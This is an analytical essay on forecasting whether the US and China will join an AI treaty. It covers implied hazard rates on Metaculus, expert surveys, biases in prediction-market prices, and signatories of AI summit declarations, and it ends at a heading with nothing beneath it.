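In July 2025 the community prediction on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) was 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. The 2025 part resolved on January 1 of that year, so the other deadlines probably fall on January 1 too. That left 4.5 years until the 2030 deadline, and the implied hazard rates are:

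- To 2030: −ln(0.81)/4.5 = 4.7% a year
- From 2030 to 2035: −ln(0.70/0.81)/5 = 2.9% a year
- From 2035 to 2040: −ln(0.60/0.70)/5 = 3.1% a year

If the hazard rate had stayed at 4.7%, the forecasts would have been 36% by 2035 and 49% by 2040. The forecasters apparently thought the annual chance of a treaty would fall by more than a third after 2030.

A drop like this can be reasonable, because forecasters don't know the true hazard rate and years without a treaty are evidence that it's low. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 13% chance that the two governments are fairly close to a deal, with a hazard rate of 30% a year, and an 87% chance that they are far from one, with a rate of 2.5%. Neither rate changes, but the combined forecast is 19% by 2030, 31% by 2035 and 39% by 2040, almost exactly what Metaculus displayed. If 2030 arrives without a treaty, the chance that the governments were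 close to a deal falls from 13% to 4%, so the forecast for later years depends mostly on the low rate.

Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with how long treaties take. Governments rarely finish a negotiation in its first few months, and a constant hazard rate doesn't account for this. In July 2025 the two countries weren't negotiating an AI treaty, and the deadline was 4.5 years away, the same as Guest's average before any allowance for urgency. To be parties by 2030, they would have had to start almost immediately and then ratify quickly. The yearly chance should therefore be lower before 2030 than after it.

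A simpler explanation is that people settle on a number for the first deadline and don't adjust it enough for later ones. Tetlock and colleagues describe this habit and give the example of a forecaster who answers 50% for 5 years, 60% for 10 years and 60% for 25 years.

The June 2026 forecasts on the companion question, about signing a treaty, follow a different pattern. They are 12%, 36% and 45%, which imply hazard rates of about 3.6% a year to 2030, 6.4% from then to 2035 and 3.0% after that. This is closer to what one would expect if negotiations take years. But forecasts on two nearly identical questions shouldn't disagree about whether the early 2030s are more promising than the late 2020s. Both questions had small crowds, and it's probably best not to read much into the shape of either curve.

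### How a forecast should fall over time

If a deadline is fixed and nothing happens, the forecast should fall because less time is left. In October 2024, Metaculus displayed 20% for being party to a treaty by 2030. With 5.2 years remaining, the implied hazard rate was −ln(0.80)/5.2 = 4.3% a year. At that rate, the forecast should have fallen to 1 − exp(−0.043 × 4.2) = 16.5% by October 2025, with 4.2 years remaining. Metaculus displayed 16% that month.

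A forecaster who expects this decline should still start at 20%, not 16.5%. In October 2024 there was a 4.2% chance that a treaty would arrive within the year and raise the forecast to 100%, and a 95.8% chance that none would and the forecast would fall to 16.5%. The probability-weighted average of those outcomes is 0.042 × 100% + 0.958 × 16.5% = 20%. Forecasters who stay at 20% for the whole year have in effect raised their estimate of the hazard rate from 4.3% to 5.3%, perhaps without noticing.

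The close match between 16.5% and 16% proves little, because there were only 22 forecasters in October 2025 and one or two of them could have moved the median by several points. The forecasts for the other deadlines fit less well. The 2035 forecast should have fallen from 30% to 27.5% over the same year, but it fell to 25%. The 2040 forecast should have fallen from 37% to about 36% by July 2025, but it rose to 40%.

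The signing question fits even less well. Its forecast fell from 35% in January 2025 to 12% in June 2026. The passage of time alone would have lowered it only to about 26%, so more than half of the fall needs another explanation, such as bad news, new forecasters or a starting figure that was too high.

### Shocks and risk awareness moments

The main objection to these calculations is that political hazard rates aren't constant. They can stay near zero for years and then jump after a war, an accident or a change of leader. Arms control between Washington and Moscow roughly followed this pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, it was often slow in the 1970s and depended on the broader relationship between the two countries. The pace quickened as the Cold War ended in the late 1980s, and cooperation has deteriorated sharply in recent years.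 An average hazard rate over the whole period would have been too low in 1987 and is probably too high now.

Most of the evidence that people can forecast politics covers much shorter periods. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Good Judgment Project, a large US-funded forecasting tournament, collected forecasts made 1 to 549 days ahead. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts are a rare exception. In them, specialists did better than other forecasters on the spread of nuclear weapons but no better on changes to national borders. As the forecast period lengthened, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Forecasters also overestimated the risk of nuclear proliferation and underestimated how often borders would change.

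A bomb program takes years of visible work, while one decision to go to war can move a border. An AI treaty is probably in between, since the decision to negotiate could come suddenly but the negotiation would take years. The study was small, though, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

Guest calls the kind of shock that might lead to an AI agreement a "risk awareness moment". After such a moment, key people are worried enough about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. These people might be officials, the public or staff at AI companies, and their concern could build gradually without any single accident. Guest thinks alarm in either the United States or China might be enough for an agreement, because the worried country could offer the other something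 in return for agreeing.

If officials and the public in both countries have had such a moment and advocates push hard for an agreement, Guest gives a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they want, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would then follow. The chance of both is about 40%. Guest estimates that an agreement would take around four years, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight.

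These estimates imply a very uneven hazard rate. If the moment had come by December 2026, the chance of a signed agreement would be about 11% before 2030, 38% before 2035 and 40% before 2040. About two-thirds of that 40% falls in the early 2030s, because most successful talks would last into the 2030s, and if the governments hadn't signed by 2035 they probably never would. The June 2026 Metaculus forecasts of 12%, 36% and 45% are similar, probably by luck, since many of those forecasters presumably doubted that any such moment had come.

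The Bristol AI Safety Centre later tried to estimate when these moments would happen among policy elites. Its report gave a 44% chance that one was already under way in the United States. For China, the figure is 54% in the summary and 57% in the main text. If one hadn't happened yet, the report gave a 60% chance that it would by 2026. If that 60% applies to the United States, the chance of one there by 2026 is 1 − 0.56 × 0.40 = 78%. Overall, the author thought there was at least a 40% chance of enough time to put an agreement in place while it would still be useful.

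Nobody can check these numbers. Many alarming statements about AI came out in 2026, including calls from the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister for international rules, but there is no agreed test for when drastic measures have become "possible". A forecasting platform would probably have to annul the question. The report's 44% estimate that the moment had already come reflects the same problem, since forecasters can usually look up whether something has happened.

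Alarm might not lead to action either. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 US national security practitioners. In written comments, respondents widely recognized that the country has no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control over AI.

### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can account for a shock more directly by making separate forecasts for worlds with and without it. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a serious AI accident before 2030, and a treaty a 24% chance if the accident happens and a 4% chance if it doesn't. The overall forecast is 0.30 × 24% + 0.70 × 4% = 10%. If the accident happens, the forecaster can update to 24%. If someone else's overall forecast is 20%, the two can compare their estimates to find out whether they disagree about accidents or about how governments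 would respond.

The 2023 workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute used this approach. Participants gave a 10% chance that the United States would restrict the computation used in training runs by 2025, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. They expected a warning shot to make previously unthinkable policies acceptable. But the definition of a moderate catastrophe was fairly loose. It required a disaster that led at least one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern, which could happen without legislators being alarmed enough to pass a law.

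The workshop's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Participants gave an 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030, which at a constant hazard rate means about a one-in-three chance before 2025. If the 10% applies to a world without a catastrophe, the overall chance of restrictions by 2025 is about 17%. Yet participants gave only 15% for restrictions on computing capacity by 2027, two years later. The questions may have covered slightly different policies, and different groups of five or six people may have answered them, so a gap this small isn't surprising. The check is still useful, and it is possible only because some of the forecasts were conditional.

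Another problem with conditional questions is that at least half of each pair can't be scored. On Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, 11 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it didn't. The condition resolved Yes and no treaty followed, so the 1% forecast resolved No and Metaculus annulled the other. Readers would most want to know whether the four-point difference was right, but no outcome could settle that. The difference also might not have been about cause and effect. A TikTok ban could make a treaty harder to reach, or it could just be a sign that relations were already bad.

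Forecasters also have to decide which conditions are worth asking about. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, tested a method for this called conditional trees. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, meaning people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The process went like this:

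1. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
2. They named events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that probability.
3. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria.
4. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen.

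The researchers then ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. An event has to be both reasonably likely and important to score well. In the treaty example above, an accident would raise the forecast from 10% to 24%, and no accident would lower it to 4%, so the forecaster can expect a change of 0.30 × 14 + 0.70 × 6 = 8.4 points. An event that would raise the forecast all the way to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening gives an expected change of just 1.6 points. (The researchers' own measure is more complicated, but it works on the same principle.)

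Questions from the interviews that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of those popular questions, about restrictions on computing, scored 0.13% of the maximum possible value, while the best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. Computing restrictions could still matter, because the superforecasters may have thought them unlikely, or may have thought extinction so improbable that restrictions would hardly change it. Only eight people took part, making rushed estimates about events decades away, so the ratios could easily be quite different in a larger study. The method would probably suit a US–China treaty, because forecasters could first ask about things that have to come earlier, such as formal talks or a shared way to verify training runs.

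### Expert panels in 2026

Large expert surveys avoid the problem of tiny crowds, but they often measure something other than the chance of an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts from April to June 2026 and received 362 responses. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. The largest group thought that a US–China deal was the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement. But an expert could choose that answer and still see only a 2% chance that such a deal would happen and lead to a binding agreement. Brandt and Segal call a US–China deal a "dim prospect".

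*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, a summary article by Brandt and Segal, overstates one of CFR's findings on shocks. It says that more than 70% consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. In the full results, more than 70% thought that a serious accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which doesn't show that they considered an accident the most likely trigger. The sample was also unusual, since CFR recruited from its own members and partner institutions, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

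In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 61% said the United States should pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons. This measures support, and is fairly weak evidence that such agreements will happen.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives probabilities for governments acting alone. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel put the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030. If each date means the start of that year, the experts' figures imply a nearly constant hazard rate of 18% to 20% a year. That is about five times the rate that Metaculus forecasters gave a signed US–China treaty before 2030, which seems reasonable because any one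 of the three authorities could act without the others' agreement.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because the question was about restricting a release, and both models had already been released.

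## What a market price means when the payout is years away

Traders who stake real money lose something by waiting for a question to resolve, unlike Metaculus forecasters. Someone who buys a contract in December 2026 on a treaty by the end of 2029 may have that money tied up for three years, so traders can know that a price is wrong and still have no reason to correct it. For unlikely events, most of these uncorrected prices are too high.

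### The lock-up calculation

Suppose the true chance of a treaty is 1%, the contract has three years to run, and anyone can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Yes is trading at 12 cents. A trader who knows the true chance considers betting against it:

1. A bet against the treaty means buying No, which costs 100 − 12 = 88 cents.
2. No pays $1 with a 99% chance, so the trader can expect 99 cents in three years.
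3. The same 88 cents in a savings account would grow to 88 × 1.04³ = 99 cents.

Buying No at about 88 cents does no better than the savings account, and it's riskier. If Yes were any cheaper, No would cost more and be a worse choice than saving. Well-informed traders will therefore push Yes down to about 12 cents and no lower. If the true chance of Yes is q, the annual interest rate is r and the payout is T years away, they stop when the price of Yes reaches 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T.

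These traders wouldn't buy Yes at 12 cents either. A 1% chance of $1 in three years is worth about 0.9 cents today, so they do best by staying out at any price between 0.9 and 12 cents. With these interest rates, the gap is about 11 cents wide whatever the true chance is.

The calculation doesn't explain why anyone would pay 12 cents. To expect to match the savings account, a buyer would have to believe the chance was 13.5%. Some people may believe that, and others may hope to resell after good news. Without such buyers, Yes can just as easily trade at 2 cents.

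The lock-up also affects the two sides unequally. At a price of 5 cents, a trader who thinks Yes is one cent too cheap expects a 20% return over three years. A trader who thinks it is one cent too expensive has to stake 95 cents on No, for an expected return of about 1% over the same period. Traders who think the price is too low will therefore often find the bet worthwhile, but those who think it is too high almost never will.

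### What interest on positions changes

A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. If it pays rate i, waiting costs the trader only r − i, which replaces r in the formula. The table gives the highest Yes price that well-informed traders would have no incentive to bet against if the true chance stayed at 1%.

| Years left | 4% elsewhere, no interest on positions | 4% elsewhere, 3.5% on positions | 8% elsewhere, 3.5% on positions |
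|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0 cents | 2.5 cents | 13.2 cents |
| 2 | 8.5 cents | 2.0 cents | 9.3 cents |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 1.5 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 0 | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent |

In the first column, the price of Yes could drift from 12 cents to 1 cent without any news or anyone changing their mind. A reader who converted those prices into hazard rates would wrongly conclude that the chance of a treaty had fallen steeply.

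In early December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions, including the collateral behind them. It can change the rate at any time. To qualify, users must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when the program began in October 2024, according to Kalshi's announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*.

As of March 2026, Polymarket paid 4%, also variable, but only on 13 listed events. These covered American elections, a ceasefire in Ukraine and whether leaders such as Xi Jinping would leave office. None was about AI, so someone betting against an AI treaty there would have earned nothing while waiting. The first column of the table is therefore the better guide to an AI treaty contract on Polymarket, and the second to one on Kalshi.

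Even a generous interest rate doesn't make a No contract equivalent to a government bond. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, points out that the trader can lose the whole stake and that the platforms pay interest on a position's current value, not its cost. If a trader spends $500 on contracts and the price halves, the trader earns interest on $250. Traders who would otherwise buy stocks may also find 3.5% unattractive, which is why the last column is so similar to the first.

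### Evidence on time to expiry

Maresca recounts that Werner Antweiler showed in 2012 that the cost of waiting keeps traders out of long-dated markets and pulls prices toward 50%. In 2013 Lionel Page and Robert Clemen tested for this effect using more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early prediction market. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry, but further out, unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points.

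It's hard to know how much of that error came from the lock-up, because people also know less about distant events. Maresca tried to separate the two effects by simulating markets with AI language models as traders. The traders got the same information whether the market ran for four days or two years, and Maresca knew the true probability of each event. Half the markets paid interest on positions.

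The longer wait distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the roughly 6 points that Antweiler's model would predict. It affected participation much more, with traders putting 75% of their wealth into the short markets and 17% into the long ones. Paying interest raised the share in long markets to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy.

The result suggests that the 12-cent example is close to a worst case, at least among sensible traders. But other researchers have found that markets of language models price assets more rationally than markets of people do. If real markets attract buyers who overpay for unlikely events, losing most of the traders who would bet against those buyers could affect prices much more than it did in the simulation. Nobody had good data from real markets when Maresca was writing, because neither platform had paid interest long enough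 for many multi-year contracts to resolve.

### Overpaying for long shots

Gamblers have overpaid for unlikely winners since at least the 1940s, when a psychologist documented the habit at racetracks. Economists call it the favorite–longshot bias. Because the bias also appears in markets that are about to close, having money tied up for years can't be the only cause.

In *Makers and Takers* (2026), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from no more than ten days before closing. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. The overpricing is small in cents but large relative to the stake. For example, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by 2 cents, so its buyers lose an average of 40% before fees.

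For political contracts, their regression implies that a Yes contract priced at 5 cents wins about 3.2% of the time. They can reproduce the overall pattern with a model in which traders' beliefs lie about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. In that model, the average trader believes an event with a 1% chance has a 5.4% chance. The bias seems to be weakening, and was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024.

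The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, although the margin of error includes zero. Giving every contract equal weight reduced the loss to 6.3%. Grouping related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and giving every group equal weight turned the loss into a 4.1% gain.

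A few events with many contracts, or with a lot of money bet on them, can therefore create most of the apparent bias. Long-shot political contracts did lose money on average, both per contract and per dollar. But an AI treaty contract is usually the only one on its event, and it may not behave like a contract on a long-shot candidate in a crowded presidential primary.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also looked at events where traders can use the same collateral to bet against several outcomes at once. If tied-up money caused the bias, the bias should be smaller in those events, but it wasn't. This counts against a simple lock-up explanation, but only weakly when contracts run for years. Two thirds of the purchases in their data were bets on cryptocurrency prices, many of which resolve within hours, so little of the money was tied up for long.

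### Fees and thin trading

Fees matter much less than the lock-up for a contract priced near zero. Polymarket charges a fee only to traders who accept an existing offer. The fee per share is rate × p × (1 − p), where p is the price. As of November 2026, the rate was zero for geopolitics, 0.01 for politics other than elections and 0.05 for technology. A contract on an AI treaty could plausibly belong in any of the three categories. Even at the highest rate, buying 100 No shares at 95 cents costs an extra 24 cents on a $95 stake.

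For most of the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi used the same fee formula with a rate of 0.07, which comes to about 34 cents on that trade. Flat fees are worse for long shots. The trade publication InGame lists the broker Robinhood's charge as 2 cents per contract, which is 40% of the price of a 5-cent Yes.

Thin trading is a bigger problem for anyone reading the price. In one inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues describe, traders could buy Yes at 32 cents or sell it at 28, and Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. Only $33.60 of Yes was on offer at 32 cents, and buying any of it would have raised the displayed probability by four points. A change that size would be most of the price of a treaty contract trading near 5 cents.

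The median Kalshi contract in their data had attracted about $9,000 in total bets, even after they dropped every contract below $1,000. More trading doesn't remove the long-shot bias. It was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but they also found it in the other four fifths, with little difference among those four. They suggest that even the busiest markets are too small and too risky to attract professional investors. Polymarket tries to counter thin trading by paying people who leave offers standing near the current price, according to its *Liquidity Rewards*.

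### Play money

Users can't put Manifold's mana in a savings account, but holding a long-dated position keeps them from betting that mana on other Manifold questions, many of which resolve within weeks. A skilled user might grow a balance by 30% a year through such bets. At that rate, a No contract with a 99% chance of paying out in three years is worth only 45% of its face value today, so the Yes price could stay as high as 55%.

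Over several years, even a modest rate of return elsewhere affects how much a trader should pay for a position. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% with nine traders and about seven years to run. If mana grows at 4% a year elsewhere on the site, a user who was certain that no moratorium would happen should pay at most 76% for No, but No costs 77% when Yes is at 23%.

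Loans can make it easier to hold a long-dated bet. Manifold has at times given users interest-free loans of part of the mana they had staked on open questions, to be repaid when the question resolved. If a site lends back 2% of the remaining stake each day, the user has 87% of the original stake back after 100 days and can bet it elsewhere, so there is little disadvantage to waiting. The user still bears the full loss if the bet is wrong, and may be tempted to borrow against too many long-dated positions at once.

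A subsidy is extra mana in the pool that users trade against, and users who move the price toward the right answer can win it. This gives people a reason to trade on an obscure question, and it takes a larger bet to move the price. But the prize is fixed, while users give up more the longer their mana is tied up. The listed subsidy for the market on the proposed TAISC treaty is 250 mana, a quarter of what a new user gets for free. That is unlikely to attract much careful research on a question that may not resolve until the end of 2030.

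### How calibration varies on Kalshi and Polymarket

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares prices with outcomes on the two real-money platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, in the most detail so far. It covers 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts, starting in July 2021 for Kalshi and March 2023 for Polymarket and running to the end of 2025. Of these trades, 4.9 million on Kalshi and 45.7 million on Polymarket were in political contracts.

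Le sorted the Kalshi trades by six subjects, nine lengths of time to resolution and four trade sizes, which makes 216 groups. For each group Le fitted the equation

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the price and q is the chance that the event happens. The intercept a captures a general lean toward Yes or No. If a is near zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

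| Platform and subject | 3–6 hours left | 1–2 days | 1 week–1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Polymarket, politics | 1.51 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| Kalshi, sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Kalshi, weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Kalshi, finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |

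Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every distance from resolution. On Kalshi, a political contract at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponds to about an 83% chance. When Le compared prices directly with how often events happened, without using the equation, politics was still by far the worst-calibrated subject. Averaged over all subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before resolution to 1.32 more than a month out, in line with the earlier Intrade results.

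Trade size mattered only in politics. On Kalshi the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. The large trades therefore happened at less accurate prices, although people who stake more might be expected to know more. The pattern was weaker on Polymarket and disappeared once Le allowed for many trades belonging to the same contract. Le suggests that strong convictions on both sides of political questions may hold prices near the middle, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

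The precision of these slopes is easy to overestimate because thousands of trades on one election are evidence about only one outcome. After allowing for that, Le estimated that roughly half of the variation between the 216 groups was noise.

The last column also suggests that the lock-up explains only part of the pull toward 50%. Kalshi paid interest on positions for about the final 15 months of the data, while Polymarket paid none until September 2025. If the lock-up were the main cause, long-dated political prices should have been more distorted on Polymarket, but they were much less distorted. This isn't a clean test, because the two platforms list different contracts.

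### What this implies for a treaty contract at 5 cents

A price of 5 cents means odds of 19 to 1 against. With the Kalshi slope of 1.73 and no intercept, the odds become 19^1.73, or about 163 to 1, which is a 0.6% chance. With the Polymarket slope of 1.08, they become about 24 to 1, or 4.0%. The other studies give figures closer to the Polymarket one, though converting their averages to a single price gives only a rough estimate.

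| Evidence | Chance implied by a 5-cent Yes |
|---|---|
| Le, Kalshi politics, over a month left | 0.6% |
| Bürgi and colleagues, Kalshi politics, last ten days | 3.2% |
| Le, Polymarket politics, over a month left | 4.0% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, weighted by money spent | 4.0% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, every contract equal | 4.7% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, every event equal | 5.2% |

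The 0.6% is not a measured probability for an AI treaty. Le's political contracts were mostly about elections and the actions of American administrations, and about 40% of those on Kalshi resolved Yes. The "over a month" group combines contracts with five weeks left and contracts with two years left. Le needed to know the outcomes, so the Kalshi estimates exclude contracts still open at the end of 2025, including any that will be decided in 2029. The main analysis also left out prices below 5 cents, so a 5-cent contract is at the bottom of the range Le fitted. Because the sample has few or no treaty contracts, it can suggest the direction of the error but not its size.

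A market price may not equal traders' average belief. In 2006 the economist Charles Manski showed that if traders stake everything they have on the side they prefer, a price p is consistent with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p². For a contract priced at 5 cents on the dollar, that range is 0.25% to 9.75%. Other economists later showed that the price does equal the average belief under different assumptions about how much people bet.

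### From a displayed price to a range

For example, a contract with three years to run might display 5%, with offers to buy Yes at 3 cents and to sell it at 7.

1. Use the two offers and ignore the last trade. If only a few dollars are available at those prices, look at the next offers too.
2. Compute G = (1 + r − i)^T, where r is the interest available elsewhere and i is what the platform pays on this particular contract. With 4% elsewhere, G is 1.125 if the platform pays nothing and 1.015 if it pays 3.5%.
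3. The lowest chance consistent with the offers is 1 − (1 − buying offer) × G, or zero if that is negative. The highest is the selling offer × G. This gives 0% to 7.9% without interest and 1.5% to 7.1% with it.
4. Convert the midpoint with slopes of 1.08 and 1.73, which gives 4.0% and 0.6%. Don't apply the slopes to the results of step 3, because they already include whatever the lock-up did to past prices.
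5. Take the widest range from steps 3 and 4. Here that is 0% to 8% without interest and 0.6% to 7% with it. The lower half deserves more weight, since most of the evidence suggests that cheap political contracts are overpriced.

With a range this wide, a base rate or a hazard rate is usually a better guide to the treaty's chances than the price, and a move from 5 to 6 cents means almost nothing. Larger moves are more informative. If the offers rose to 28 and 32 cents with three years left and no interest, step 3 would give 19% to 36%, and even the steeper slope would give about 19%.

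## Who signs AI summit declarations

Governments have adopted a declaration at each of the four AI summits since 2023. No legislature has to approve a declaration, so a president or prime minister can decide on the day whether to sign.

The host government drafts the text, other governments send back comments, and the host settles on a version that leaders can accept or refuse. Most of this happens in private. For the Paris summit of February 10–11, 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) and its *End of Written Procedure* (2025) record the European side of the process:

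- **November 19, 2024:** The European Commission tells member states that it intends to endorse the summit's statements.
- **December 2:** The member states authorize the Commission to negotiate.
- **January 14, 21 and 31, 2025:** National officials discuss drafts and send written comments.
- **February 4:** The Commission submits the final version.
- **February 6:** All the member states approve it in a written vote.

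Almost three months before the summit, the European Union was therefore already planning to sign, though its member states had not yet discussed any draft. Outsiders got a detailed look at the text only in the week before the summit. *Leaked*, an article by the AI news site Transformer, included a full draft dated January 30. The statement that leaders adopted on February 11 matches it almost word for word.

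A question on who would sign in Paris could have opened in November 2023, after Britain's summit, when France was due to host the next full one. It would have run for 15 months. For the first year nobody knew who would be the American president, and for nearly all 15 months there was no text to read. For long-dated questions like this, most of the useful information arrives in the last week or two.

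### The record at four summits

| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

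The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was a surprise at the time. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called it a remarkable feat, given how little else they agreed on. The Seoul Declaration came from a much smaller meeting of mostly Western leaders. Ministers in Seoul issued a separate statement the next day, backed by more countries, but China signed neither. Seoul also hosted a summit on military AI that September, so a forecast question about "the Seoul declaration" has to specify the document.

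Sources differ on how many countries signed the Paris statement. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the 58 countries in the table. The French presidency's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), also has 58 country entries, but it lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and adds organizations such as the AI company Hugging Face. Climate Action counted 61 countries. A forecasting question on whether at least 60 countries would sign could therefore have resolved either way, depending on the source.

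Signatory lists can also grow after a summit ends, so a forecast question needs a cutoff date as well as a source. The New Delhi declaration had 88 endorsers on February 21, 2026, and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

### The missing forecasts

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold seems to have had a question on whether a particular government would sign any of these declarations, and it's unclear whether Polymarket did. There is therefore no known opening probability or price movement to compare with which governments signed.

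The forecasting questions closest to this topic concern the Bletchley summit. In Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, 43 people forecast whether those institutions would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" on safety. It resolved No, so signing the declaration evidently wasn't enough to count. On Manifold, Tom David created markets on whether Britain would invite China, listed at 81% with 29 traders, and whether China would decline, listed at 2% with 37 traders. China was invited and attended. David's market on whether the summit would lead to an international institution for governing AI is listed at 6%.

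Questions about AI treaties don't cover who signs summit declarations. Mantic displays a set of predictions for 2026 that includes an "international treaty/agreement centered on AI", but the creator ruled that texts like the Bletchley and Seoul declarations don't count because they aren't binding. Forecasters were asking who would attend the summits and whether anything substantial would follow, but not who would sign. Signature questions would be worth asking because they are easy to resolve from an official list and, as in Paris, the answer isn't always obvious.

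### Why the United States and Britain stayed out in Paris

The Paris statement sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation, good effects on jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. It announces a platform for public-interest AI and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use. It also cites many UN agreements and bodies.

The Paris statement praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits but doesn't repeat their warnings about severe risks. In Seoul, governments had agreed to work on defining when a model's risks would be severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for Paris. As Transformer pointed out, the Paris text doesn't mention such thresholds.

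A British government spokesperson said the same day that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint anything in the text that the government disagreed with. A footnote does limit the statement to civil uses of AI, but according to the same footnote, previous summits had taken that approach too, and Britain had signed their declarations.

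The American reasons are less certain. Neither the US nor Britain immediately explained why it had not signed, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, but that is more an argument against European law than against the declaration, which imposes no regulation. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

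According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defense think tank RUSI, The Times reported on the summit's first day that the United States had stipulated that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The final statement leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two. France could have tried to win US support by cutting those passages, but the EU's member states had already approved the text, so a major rewrite would probably have meant asking all of them again.

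Some of this was public before the signing. *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) reported on February 4, a week ahead, that Vance was coming. The draft leaked that same week, and Transformer judged that American officials looked unlikely to sign it. The Times published its report on February 10. Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* (2025) said that by the next morning, media reports suggested neither Britain nor the United States would sign the text as it stood. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* noted that President Macron's team was playing down the declaration's importance, which diplomats don't usually do when they expect everyone to sign.

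### A retrospective forecast for Paris

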